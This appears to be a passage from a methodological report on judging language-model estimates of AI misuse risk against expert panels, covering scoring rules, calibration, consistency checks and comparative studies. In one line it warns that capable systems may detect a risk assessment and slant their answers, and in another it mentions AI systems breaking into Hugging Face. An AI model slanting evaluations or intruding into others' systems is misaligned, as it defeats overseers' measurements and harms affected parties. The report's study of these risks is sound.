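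Many proxy questions ask for a rate, such as the share of puzzles an AI system solves. If the true rate is q and the estimate is p, then:

expected Brier score = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

If the true rate is 25%, a perfect estimate has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and an estimate of 35% has an expected score of 0.1975. The scores differ by only 0.01, but a ten-percentage-point error is as large as the effects SaferAI's experts were estimating. The average size of the error, in percentage points, is easier to interpret.

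The Brier score adds little penalty when someone greatly overestimates the chance of a rare event. If an attack has a 0.1% yearly chance and someone says 1%, their expected Brier score rises only from 0.00100 to 0.00108, but a risk model that used their answer would overstate the damage tenfold. The expected logarithmic score, which uses minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, nearly doubles, from 0.0079 to 0.0146. That makes it a better choice for questions about epidemics, although a single answer of 0% for something that then happens gives an infinite penalty.

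A Brier score also mixes two skills, which a standard formula separates:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + unavoidable uncertainty

Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 20% of the events on a list happen. A forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.16. A second forecaster sorts the list into halves, says 10% for one half and 30% for the other, and is right about both rates. She is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.15, because she also discriminates.

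To measure calibration alone, researchers sort the estimates into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare each bin's average estimate with what happened:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of questions in the bin) × |average estimate − observed rate|

Even a perfectly calibrated estimator will show some calibration error by chance. Lorenz and Fritz simulated such an estimator 10,000 times and found that chance alone could produce an error of four or five percentage points when each score rested on 40 tasks, but at most 0.6 points with 1,507 tasks. A calibration error of three points could therefore be noise on a small benchmark but a real fault on a large one. Errors within a bin can also cancel out. If an estimator predicts 45% for two AI systems whose real scores are 20% and 70%, its calibration error is zero.

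The simplest measure for ranges is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the truth. Coverage should match the stated confidence, but with only a few questions it can reveal only gross overconfidence. Someone who gives ten perfectly calibrated 80% ranges has an 11% chance of capturing the truth all ten times and a 12% chance of capturing it six times or fewer. Coverage is also easy to game, since eight absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones give 80% coverage.

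The quantile score takes width into account. A quantile is a value that the truth has a stated chance of falling below, and for a stated quantile with chance τ the penalty is:

τ × (truth − quantile), if the truth is higher

(1 − τ) × (quantile − truth), if the truth is lower

An 80% range normally runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. Adding the penalties for its two ends gives a simple rule:

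penalty = 0.1 × width of the range + distance by which the truth lies outside it

A range of 20% to 40% receives a penalty of 2 points if it contains the true value and 7 points if the true value is 45%. The useless range of 0% to 100% always receives a penalty of 10 points. When the estimates are numbers of attempts or dollar amounts, researchers should apply the scoring rule to their logarithms. Otherwise, the questions with the largest numbers will determine the result.

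### Accuracy on proxy questions

None of these scores can be applied to the malware question, so Lorenz and Fritz apply some of them to benchmark results. They hide one AI system's result and have the language-model panel estimate it from the other systems' results and descriptions. This produces dozens of checkable answers with little effort.

A good result means something only if it beats a simple rule. One rule that Lorenz and Fritz use predicts each hidden score as the average of the remaining systems' scores. Its correlation with the true scores is exactly −1, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest and hiding a low score raises it. Almost any sensible estimator will therefore achieve a higher correlation. Comparing the average size of the errors would be fairer, and using a rule that is harder to beat, such as copying the score of the most similar system, would be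 fairer still.

The more serious objection is that predicting benchmark scores is a different task from predicting attacks. One panellist estimated GPT-4o's score at around 30% because it rated the system above one listed competitor and below some others. That reasoning is sensible, but unlike the malware question, it requires no knowledge of criminals, defenders or victims.

Lorenz and Fritz consider failure on proxies disqualifying, which seems too strict a test for some experts. Someone who has spent years investigating ransomware gangs may not know how AI systems score on puzzles but still know a lot about what stops an attack. Lorenz and Fritz also gave the benchmark questions only to language models, so a comparison with people would require giving human experts the same questions.

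A closer test is to predict the results of uplift studies, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* proposes using to check individual parts of a risk model. Predicting several of them correctly would be some evidence that an estimator understands how ability turns into success. It would not show whether the estimator can judge how many people attempt attacks or how much damage they do, so researchers should report accuracy separately for each kind of proxy.

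### Response to evidence

An estimator can be accurate by luck or memory without using the evidence it is given. To detect this, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the benchmark test with different amounts of information. In one version, the panel received only numbers, without the names of the benchmark or the AI systems. Other versions restored the benchmark description, the system descriptions, or both.

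An estimator's accuracy should improve as relevant information is added. If it doesn't, the estimator may be recalling the answers or following a pattern in the numbers. BountyBench gives three scores for each system and Cybench only one, so it is much easier to guess well from the numbers alone on BountyBench.

For the malware question, researchers can check only whether an estimate moves in the right direction. The estimated success rate should fall if they add that staff watch the victim's network around the clock, and rise if they add that the group includes an experienced programmer. In the second case, the estimated uplift may well shrink because the group needs less help. Researchers should also add irrelevant details, such as the colour of the victim's office building, to check that the estimates stay the same.

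A language model could pass the directional tests without understanding much, because the wording of a new fact often shows which way the researcher expects the estimate to move. Getting the size of the change right is harder, and researchers can't check it because nobody knows how far a solved puzzle or a better-staffed security team should move the estimate.

The same test is hard to run on people. An expert can't forget a fact and answer again, so organisers would have to split the panel at random and give the evidence to only one half. With nine experts, the difference between the halves would mostly reflect which experts were in each.

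### Coherence

If the assumed AI system can solve a harder task in addition to all the easier ones, the estimated risk should not be lower than for a system that can solve only the easier ones. Five tasks make ten pairs, and a simple measure is the number of pairs in which the harder task has the lower estimate.

The rule depends on the tasks being ranked correctly. It applies to the total risk with fixed defences, or to a fixed group of attackers. It may not apply to every step, because AI can let less skilled groups reach the later ones. Estimates below the baseline are also suspicious, since attackers can ignore a useless tool, although a misleading one could reduce their chances of success.

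Probabilities must also be consistent with one another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight language models against ten logical rules. The table applies five of these rules to misuse.

| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Malware that works 30% of the time fails 70% of the time |
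| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | Rewording the malware question without changing its meaning leaves the answer the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | A worm causing at least $10 billion in damage is no likelier than one causing at least $1 billion |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | The chance of getting in, times the chance that malware then works, is the chance of both |
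| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | The risk of an epidemic is the weighted average of the risks with and without an AI advance |

The expected-evidence rule is useful for checking estimates that are conditional on an AI capability. In the 2025 epidemic survey, the experts' median estimate of the annual risk was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. Anyone who held both views could give AI at most a 20% chance of reaching that level in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most participants expected AI to reach it after 2030, which is consistent with that limit.

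Small inconsistencies are normal, so Paleka and colleagues measure their size. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them, whatever happened. For a forecaster who gives p to an event and q to its negation, the result is:

guaranteed profit = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

Probabilities of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation give a profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a failed check. Probabilities of 1% and 89% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to gaps near zero. This makes it suitable for rare attacks, where small absolute errors can be large in proportion.

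A forecaster's consistency can indicate its accuracy. On questions from two forecasting websites, Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a forecaster's violations of the conditional rule and its Brier score, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. These results are encouraging for risk models, which often multiply conditional probabilities. Violations of the negation rule were much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the two sets of questions.

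These figures compare a small number of forecasters, and stronger language models may be better at both the checks and forecasting. Errors on a general knowledge test also predicted Brier scores, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The ten checks together predicted them only slightly better when scored by the profit measure (0.62 and 0.49), but a second measure based on sampling noise gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

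A forecaster can also be consistent but useless, since one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a language model's forecasts to obey one or two of the rules, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on the other rules. An incoherent set of estimates must contain an error, but training or prompting a language model to be coherent may hide the error without correcting it.

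### Agreement with experts

The simplest measure of agreement is the mean absolute difference. For two sets of n estimates, a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, it is:

mean absolute difference = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) ÷ n

Rank correlation measures whether two estimators put the tasks in the same order. If d is the difference between a task's places in the two orders, and there are no ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

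The rank correlation between human and model estimates is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of estimates lie to a straight line, which doesn't have to be the line on which the two estimates are equal.

Suppose two human panels and a language model estimate an attacker's chance of success for five tasks, from the easiest to the hardest.

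| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 30% | 35% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| Panel B | 27% | 28% | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Language model | 33% | 38% | 50% | 58% | 68% |

The measures give different impressions of who agrees with whom:

| Pair | Mean absolute difference | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels A and B | 13.0 points | 1 | 0.99 |
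| Language model and panel A | 4.4 points | 1 | 0.98 |
| Language model and panel B | 17.4 points | 1 | 0.97 |

All three rank the tasks identically, so rank correlation does not reflect their differences in level. Ordinary correlation is highest between the two panels, although they are 25 points apart on the hardest task. The order may be enough to tell which AI system is more dangerous, but building a risk model requires the level. The perfect rank correlations are also unimpressive, because anyone who understands that harder tasks imply a more capable AI system will produce the same order.

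The language model's estimate is higher than both panels' on every task, although its mean absolute difference from panel A is much smaller than the difference between the two panels. The mean absolute difference doesn't show whether the model's estimates are higher or lower, so researchers should also report the average signed difference, which is +4.4 points relative to panel A and +17.4 relative to panel B.

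If the baseline is 25%, a simple rule that gives 25% for every task has a mean absolute difference of only 7.0 points from panel B. This is smaller than the difference for either panel A or the language model, even though the rule uses no information about the tasks. Agreement on small uplifts is therefore weak evidence unless an estimator clearly does better than this rule.

Ratios are more informative than differences for comparing human and model estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the amount of damage. A difference of 20 is minor between estimates of 1,000 and 1,020 attempts, but it is a threefold disagreement between estimates of 10 and 30 criminal groups. Researchers can average the absolute differences between the logarithms of the human and model estimates, then exponentiate the average to get a typical ratio.

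Researchers can compare two ranges by dividing the part they share by the total span they cover. Ranges of 30% to 60% and 40% to 70% share 20 of 40 percentage points, an overlap of 50%. Both ranges should have the same stated confidence. Even then, two wide ranges can overlap almost completely while the best guesses are far apart, so the overlap is useful only alongside the best guesses.

### Spread

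Two panels can have the same average estimate and still imply different risks. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each estimate is the attacker's chance of success at every step. Four experts' estimates are 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%, and four language-model estimates are 38%, 40%, 40% and 42%. Both sets average 40%, but the average chance of completing all four steps is 6.9% for the experts and 2.6% for the language model. Most of the experts' 6.9% comes from the person who said 70%.

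A common measure of spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. Murray and colleagues use it because it lets them compare the spread of percentages with the spread of dollar amounts. The coefficient is about 0.47 for the experts and 0.04 for the language model.

Neither a wide nor a narrow spread is good in itself. The language-model panellists might agree because the evidence is clear, or because one system is playing all four roles. Proxy questions can help separate these explanations, since a useful spread should be wider on questions where the panel's errors turn out to be larger. Mediation narrows the spread, so researchers should also measure the spread before any discussion.

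### Quality of reasons

Written rationales can show that an estimator misread the question or relied on a false claim. Lorenz and Fritz compared 1,862 rationales from people and language models by having another model, GPT-5.5, label each one. The labels recorded, for example, whether a rationale mentioned the baseline or named a technical limit on what AI could do.

Such counts favour long answers, and GPT-5.1's rationales were about three times as long as the experts'. The counts are also only weakly related to the estimates. After Lorenz and Fritz controlled for panel and question, the labels explained less than an additional 2% of the variation in estimated uplift.

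Expert reviewers could grade the arguments without knowing who wrote them, after an editor has made the arguments similar in length and style. But a panellist may give a good argument and still have reached the estimate another way. The ransom estimates, for example, rested on a calculation that was missing from some of the rationales. Researchers can test whether a stated reason affected the estimate by changing that part of the scenario. If a panellist says that offline backups keep the estimate low, removing the backups should raise it.

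### Conditions for a fair comparison

Experts and language models need to be asked the same question in the same words, because an ambiguous phrase can affect them differently. They also need the same briefing and the same opportunity to revise their estimates. Otherwise, if experts discuss a question and a language model answers it once, a difference between their estimates may only reflect the discussion. Only the supplied evidence can be identical, because experts also draw on private experience and language models on what they learned in training.

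The experts' answers and the models' answers must be combined in the same way. The four experts above have a mean of 40% and a median of 35%, so comparing one group's mean with the other's median could create a five-point gap even if both groups gave identical answers.

Panel size matters because small panels are noisy. Suppose experts' answers to a question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Two panels of five drawn from the same profession would differ by about 10 points on average. A language model that always gave the profession's exact average would differ from one such panel by about 7 points. It would therefore tend to be closer to a human panel than two human panels are to each other, because its answers contain no sampling noise. Being closer than a second panel is thus an easier test than it sounds, and a model has two chances to pass it if researchers report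 only the nearer of two panels.

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the sea-level study, they had usable answers from 14 experts and five language-model panellists. They drew many groups of five from the 14 experts and compared the language-model panel with those groups. Matching the panel sizes prevents the human panel from looking steadier or more varied merely because it is larger, but five roles played by one system are still not equivalent to five independent people.

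The human answers must not have been published before the language model's training cutoff, and the model must have no way to look them up. Experts who consult a language model while preparing their answers will tend to agree with it, so organisers now have to ask about this or forbid it. Researchers should also choose their measures before seeing the results, because with this many criteria a language model will probably score well on at least one.

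### Why agreement is not accuracy

Even a perfectly fair comparison measures only how far apart two estimators are. Each estimate can be written as the truth plus an error that both share and an error of its own:

panel's estimate = truth + shared error + panel's own error

language model's estimate = truth + shared error + language model's own error

Subtracting the language model's estimate from the expert panel's cancels out the true value and any error they share, leaving only the difference between their separate errors. If the true success rate is 10%, and the panel's estimate is 36% and the model's is 34%, the estimates are within two points of each other but both about 25 points too high.

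Experts and language models are likely to share errors in this field because both are given the same baseline and the same description of the puzzle. Both probably also draw on the same public reports of AI-assisted crime, which may exaggerate it or miss undetected attacks. A model may also have been trained on the experts' own articles, even if their answers in the study were never published.

How much a model's agreement with experts should raise confidence in their estimate depends on how often the model would agree if they were wrong. Suppose an expert panel has a 50% chance of being roughly right. An independent model might agree with the panel 60% of the time if the panel is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong, so its agreement would raise that chance to 86%. A model that relies on the same sources as the panel might agree 80% of the time if the panel is right and 60% if it is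 wrong. Its agreement would raise the chance only to 57%, although it agrees with the panel more often.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also warns that more capable systems may detect that they are taking part in a risk assessment and slant their answers. Comparing several language models may not reveal this, because they might all do it.

Disagreement between human and model judgements can be more useful than agreement because it identifies questions that deserve another look, as the ransom question did. It doesn't show which judgement is wrong, and Lorenz and Fritz rightly don't treat it as disqualifying.

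### Scoring forecasters against each other

Economists and psychologists have tried to reward good judgement on questions that never resolve. Under reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide forecasters into groups and reward each group for how close its median forecast is to another group's. The hope is that if each group expects the other to be thoughtful and well informed, its best strategy is to work out the true answer.

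Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on questions whose answers would become known. People who tried to predict other forecasters' answers were as accurate as people whose reward depended on the outcomes, and both did better than a control group. According to Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, the study had 1,284 participants, and those under reciprocal scoring had to predict the answers of a separate team of superforecasters. This probably helped, because participants had good reason to think that superforecasters would be close to the truth, but nobody has shown that any group is close to the truth about AI misuse.

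Reciprocal scoring has a clear advantage for questions about catastrophes because it allows payment as soon as both groups have answered. As Lehmann points out, an expert can't look forward to a payment that would arrive only after a disaster.

Its main weakness is that it can discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann's example is a game in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, an expert who has seen an unreported AI-assisted attack may have reason to leave it out of their estimate. Using group medians reduces the problem, since a median may contain more knowledge than any one answer, but doesn't eliminate it. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding unverifiable answers and found the evidence too sparse and weak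 to recommend any of them for practical use yet.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose extending this approach to predicting how other forecasters judge explanations and ways to reduce risk. This might measure the quality of reasons, though it would favour explanations that other forecasters already find persuasive.

Reciprocal scoring is less attractive for language models. They don't need payment to make an effort, and because they learned largely by predicting what people write, a good score might only mean that they imitate forecasters well. The choice of reference group can also determine the result. In the five-task example, the language model would score well against panel A and badly against panel B.

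### When a language model could replace an expert

To test formally whether a language model could replace an expert, a researcher can leave out one expert at a time, average the remaining experts' estimates, and check whether the model's estimate or the omitted expert's is closer to that average. The model passes if it does at least as well as most of the experts across many questions.

Suppose four experts give estimates of 25%, 30%, 35% and 70%, and a language model's estimate is 40%. Without the expert who said 25%, the others average 45%, so the model's estimate is 5 points from the average and the omitted expert's is 20 points away. The model's estimate is also closer when each of the other three experts is left out in turn. This is because it is a middling estimate, which is the easiest way to be close to an average. The expert who said 70% does worst by this measure, even if she is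 the only one who has seen such an attack. Replacing all four experts with language models would probably lose her view entirely.

Another approach is an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then has to show that the real difference is smaller. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough. If a language model's estimate is 4 points above the experts' average, with a standard error of 6, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a gap of nearly 16 points.

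Current panels are too small for strict equivalence tests on single questions. If experts' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, establishing agreement to within 5 points requires more than 40 experts, even when the observed difference is zero. With that spread, a panel of nine, the size of SaferAI's, could at best establish agreement to within about 11 points. Pooling questions helps less than it seems to, because the same people answer all of them and their errors are correlated. No study of AI misuse seems to have run a formal equivalence test on either single or pooled questions.

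The acceptable difference between human and model estimates should depend on how the estimate will be used. A five-percentage-point error at a step with a 25% chance of success changes the expected damage by a fifth, while the same error at a step with an 80% chance changes it by about 6%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests varying each factor to see how much the total changes. A language model could reasonably start by taking over the estimates that barely affect the total, leaving the scarce experts to work on those that affect it most.

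## What the comparisons have found

Only a few studies have compared language models with human panels on misuse questions, and the detailed comparisons all rely on two sets of human answers, from SaferAI's malware pilot and its ransomware study. The models' estimates of the chance that a step of an attack succeeds are usually close to the experts'. The estimates differ much more on how many criminals will attack, how often they will try and how much damage they will do, and these figures can change the total far more than the probabilities of success can.

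### Close on the steps, far apart on the total

For the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues compared the nine experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five experts. On the probability factors, the model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentage points or relative differences. If the experts said 40%, a 6% difference would be 6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second, and both are small compared with the gaps between human experts. The result would be more convincing if it were reported alongside the score of a rule that just repeats the baseline, since both the experts and the model start from it.

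On the quantity factors, the language model was often lower than the experts, by up to 70%. A risk model multiplies these factors, so the shortfalls compound. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, the language model's total would be this fraction of the experts':

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

A 70% shortfall on each of the three estimates would produce a 37-fold gap, but 70% was the largest shortfall, not the typical one. A 54% shortfall on each would still produce a tenfold gap. When Murray and colleagues ran both sets of answers through the full risk model, the increase in total risk calculated from the experts' answers was in some cases more than ten times that from the language model's. The gap widened as the assumed AI system became more capable.

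Even when a language model and experts give similar probabilities for each step of an attack, their overall estimates can differ substantially. In a hypothetical six-step attack, if the model's probability for every step were 94% of the experts', its overall estimate would be 69% of theirs.

The experts' total is an unreliable benchmark, though. A minority of simulation runs with very costly outcomes raised their average, and one or two experts who expect crime to surge may account for much of that effect. Some of the tenfold gap may therefore come from a few experts' high estimates rather than from low estimates by the language model.

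Estimates from the language model's five roles also varied less than those from the nine experts. The model's estimates had lower uncertainty, especially at the highest levels of AI ability, where one would expect the most uncertainty. Its ranges widened less consistently than the experts' as best guesses moved further from the group average. The model gave lower estimates for some harder tasks, so its estimate of total risk did not always rise with AI ability.

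This matters more because SaferAI has only a language model's answers for eight of its nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the totals for those eight may be systematically too low. They found that no single factor dominated AI's effect across the scenarios, and that more attackers, more attempts, better odds of success and greater damage all contributed. But if the language model is about right on the odds and too low on everything else, more of the added harm comes from the number of attacks and the damage they do than the results suggest.

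### The same questions, two more language models

Lorenz and Fritz asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 the same ransomware questions, and their results don't support the conclusion that language models are conservative about misuse. The table shows the median answers for an AI system that can solve the hardest task. The figures for groups and attempts come from the final round, and those for the ransom come from the first.

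| | Baseline | Experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Average ransom, original wording | $550,000 | $750,000 | $220,000 | $575,000 |
| Average ransom, clearer wording | $550,000 | $750,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

GPT-5.1's estimates of the number of groups and the attempts per group were both somewhat lower than the experts'. Opus 4.1's were both much higher, with nearly six times as many groups. Multiplying groups by attempts per group gives 12,000 attacks a year for the experts, about 30% fewer for GPT-5.1, and 13 times as many as the experts' figure for Opus 4.1.

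Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 come from the same company, yet one gave estimates of quantities well below the experts' and the other well above. The procedures may explain this difference as much as the models do. SaferAI warned the model in its prompts that it had been overconfident and that AI makes mistakes, and SaferAI's panellists never saw each other's answers. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by running both models through the same procedure.

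The ransom rows show how the ambiguous phrase about payment affected the comparison with the experts. The phrase led most of the language-model panellists to start from 30% of the ransom. In the final round of the rerun, which used clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the experts' at every level of AI ability. Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the experts' but rose to 1.7 times theirs at the highest level. It had extrapolated just as steeply for groups and attempts.

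Multiplying groups, attempts and ransom gives a rough index of scale. It doesn't forecast damage because it leaves out the chances of success and of payment. GPT-5.1's index is 20% of the experts' with the original wording and 65% with the clearer wording. Most of the fivefold gap under the original wording therefore came from different readings of the question.

Taking 30% of the ransom gives a figure 70% too low, and 70% is also the largest shortfall that Murray and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The match may be chance, since SaferAI wrote its own prompts for the language model. But if Sonnet made the same mistake, its damage estimate would be too low because of the wording rather than caution, and fixing the wording would remove part of the gap in total risk.

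The written rationales only partly explain the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz found that about 80% of GPT-5.1's rationales and 62% of Opus 4.1's named a technical limit on what AI could do, compared with 25% of the experts'. Opus 4.1 hedged in about 31% of its rationales and the experts in 66%. The clearest difference is that the language models mentioned the panel's average or feedback in roughly half of all their rationales, and the experts in fewer than 1%. Panellists get feedback only in the second round, so the language models must have cited it nearly every time they could. The experts also moved towards their average, but their rationales almost never mentioned it.

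### Closer to one human panel than the other

On the malware question, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both gave estimates closer to those of the first human discussion group than the second human group did. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by 5.0 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

The comparison somewhat overstates how closely the language models agree with people. The second human group gave much lower estimates than the first, and the two groups differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by 5.0 points, so it must have differed from the second by at least 11.6. Opus 4.1 was generally higher than the first group, which was generally higher than the second, so Opus must have been nearly 30 points above the second group. The human groups were also tiny. Only five people gave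 usable answers for the harder puzzles, so "closer than two human panels are to each other" means closer to three people than those three were to two others.

All the panels generally gave higher estimates for harder puzzles, from 27–34% for the easiest to 38–82% for the hardest. AI has very likely passed the level of the hardest puzzles, so the panels agreed little about the systems that matter most now.

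People and language models disagreed most on a puzzle called Unbreakable, where human estimates were 30–39% and the language models' were 51–61%. The experts had pointed out that this puzzle took people a long time but was not technically very hard. The language models' estimates seem to have been based on the puzzle's difficulty ranking, with little or no adjustment for this. If so, the experts knew something useful about the evidence, and the agreement between the language models was not evidence that they were right.

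### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz's test with hidden benchmark scores does have right answers. Besides Cybench and BountyBench, they used CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real software flaws for which an AI system must produce a working demonstration. The table gives the average error in percentage points and the correlation between estimates and true scores when the panel saw only numbers and when it had full information.

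| | GPT-5.1 error | Opus 4.1 error | Error of a simple average | Correlation, bare numbers | Correlation, full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 | −0.40 | 0.92 |

(The BountyBench correlations look at each type of task separately. Across all its scores together, both language models reached at least 0.95.)

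The panels' errors were between a quarter and a half of those from averaging the other systems' scores. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. Llama-4 Maverick, the only one of the five that doesn't reason at length before answering, did worse, with an average error of 10.8 points on Cybench. Errors were only slightly larger on systems whose Cybench scores came out after the language models' training data ended, which the models could not have memorized. On these systems, the average error was 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 for Opus 4.1.

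The estimates also depended on the evidence, as they should. When given only numbers, the panels did no better than noise on Cybench and CyberGym. The negative correlations probably arise because a panel with no other information guesses near the average of the remaining scores, and guessing that average always gives a negative correlation.

But nearly all of the improvement came from learning the names of the AI systems. Descriptions of the benchmarks barely helped, which is understandable because the other systems' scores already show how hard a benchmark is. The test therefore mainly measures knowledge of which AI systems are better than others, but the malware question doesn't give the panel any system names or other systems' results.

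On CyberGym, the panels' estimates were furthest off when the hidden system was better than every system they had been shown. This matters for misuse questions, which nearly always concern AI that is better than any the estimator has evidence on. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The panellists gave no confidence level for these ranges, so we can't tell exactly how overconfident they were, but a range that misses more than half the time on a benchmark is a poor guide to uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz advise against treating the ranges as calibrated. A risk model that turns such ranges into probability distributions, as SaferAI's does with its own estimator's ranges, may make its total estimate look more precise than it is.

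### Ice sheets

The repeat of the 2019 sea-level study tested the method outside cybersecurity. With strong warming, the experts' median estimate of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 was 120 millimetres, while both language models gave about 65.

Lorenz and Fritz describe this as tracking the experts at near horizons and diverging later. That seems generous, because although a gap of 55 millimetres is small compared with the gaps in later centuries, the experts' figure was still nearly twice as high. By 2300, GPT-5.1 was still at about half the experts' median and Opus 4.1 had roughly reached that median, so the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

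Opus 4.1 extrapolates more steeply than GPT-5.1 both here and in the ransomware study, but which model is closer to the experts depends on the study. A model's close match with one human panel on malware therefore does not assure a researcher that it will match a different panel on ransomware or ice.

The study also found that increasing the panel from five to 14 copies of GPT-5.1 barely changed the medians and ranges. A larger human panel would normally give steadier estimates because it brings in more people's knowledge, but the extra copies of GPT-5.1 evidently added no new knowledge.

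### Forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO dashboard allows a comparison on a much larger scale. Its four language models forecast whether a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity, and the institute's standing panel of experts answered a similar question in May and June 2026. The table shows the medians the institute published when it launched AIRO in September.

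| By the end of | AI-caused, AIRO | AI-caused, experts | Any cause, AIRO | Any cause, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Here the language models' probability for 2050 is three times the experts'. Nearly all of the difference concerns AI. Subtracting the median for AI from the median for all causes is crude, but it leaves about 2.5% for all other causes by 2050 in AIRO's forecasts and 2.2% in the experts'.

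The experts and the language models answered slightly different questions. The experts considered whether more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would die by its end, while AIRO's models considered an event that kills at least 10% of the population. The models also answered three or four months later, after OpenAI's systems had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Because the models could search the web, they may have read about the experts' answers before giving their own.

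Different expectations about AI progress could explain much of the gap. The experts also answered for two scenarios, and when they assumed rapid progress by 2030, their medians were 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Those are close to AIRO's figures. The language models may assign a higher probability to rapid progress than the experts do, but give similar estimates of what would follow from it. Testing this would require giving AIRO's models the same two scenarios.

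The four models' estimates for 2050 also varied widely around their median of 6%. Opus 5 gave 1.5%, which is below the experts' estimate, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. For the median to be 6%, the other two must each have given at least 4.5%, so three of the four models were clearly above the experts.

The dashboard's estimate doesn't seem very stable either, judging by one later report. The launch post gave a figure of 6% for 2050, but weeks later *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gave it as less than 5%.

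AIRO's own capability condition has a modest effect. When each language model assumed that the best AI system in March 2027 would reach the 75th percentile of its forecast, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. The experts' median for 2030 was more than twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The two results measure the effects of different changes, and a somewhat better system in six months is a far smaller change than the difference between an AI assistant and a system that matches the best humans at everything.

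For misuse, AIRO's forecasts of epidemics and cyber incidents would be more useful to compare with human estimates than its catastrophe forecasts. The institute's launch post compares only the catastrophe forecasts with human answers and leaves the rest to the dashboard. The experts' 0.3% a year in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* covers only epidemics that reach a death threshold, whereas AIRO also counts those that cause equivalent damage. AIRO's probability should therefore be higher even if the language models agree with the experts completely.

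Harford sees one advantage in the dashboard's smaller thresholds. Losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives do happen, so people can observe them and may learn something about the larger risks. If a language model kept overestimating the risk of smaller incidents, its estimates for larger ones would deserve less trust.

### How good are language models at forecasting in general?

Language models improved very quickly between 2025 and 2026 at forecasting questions whose outcomes become known. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest with questions on topics such as economic data, conflicts and prediction markets. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters'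 median on questions taken from prediction markets.

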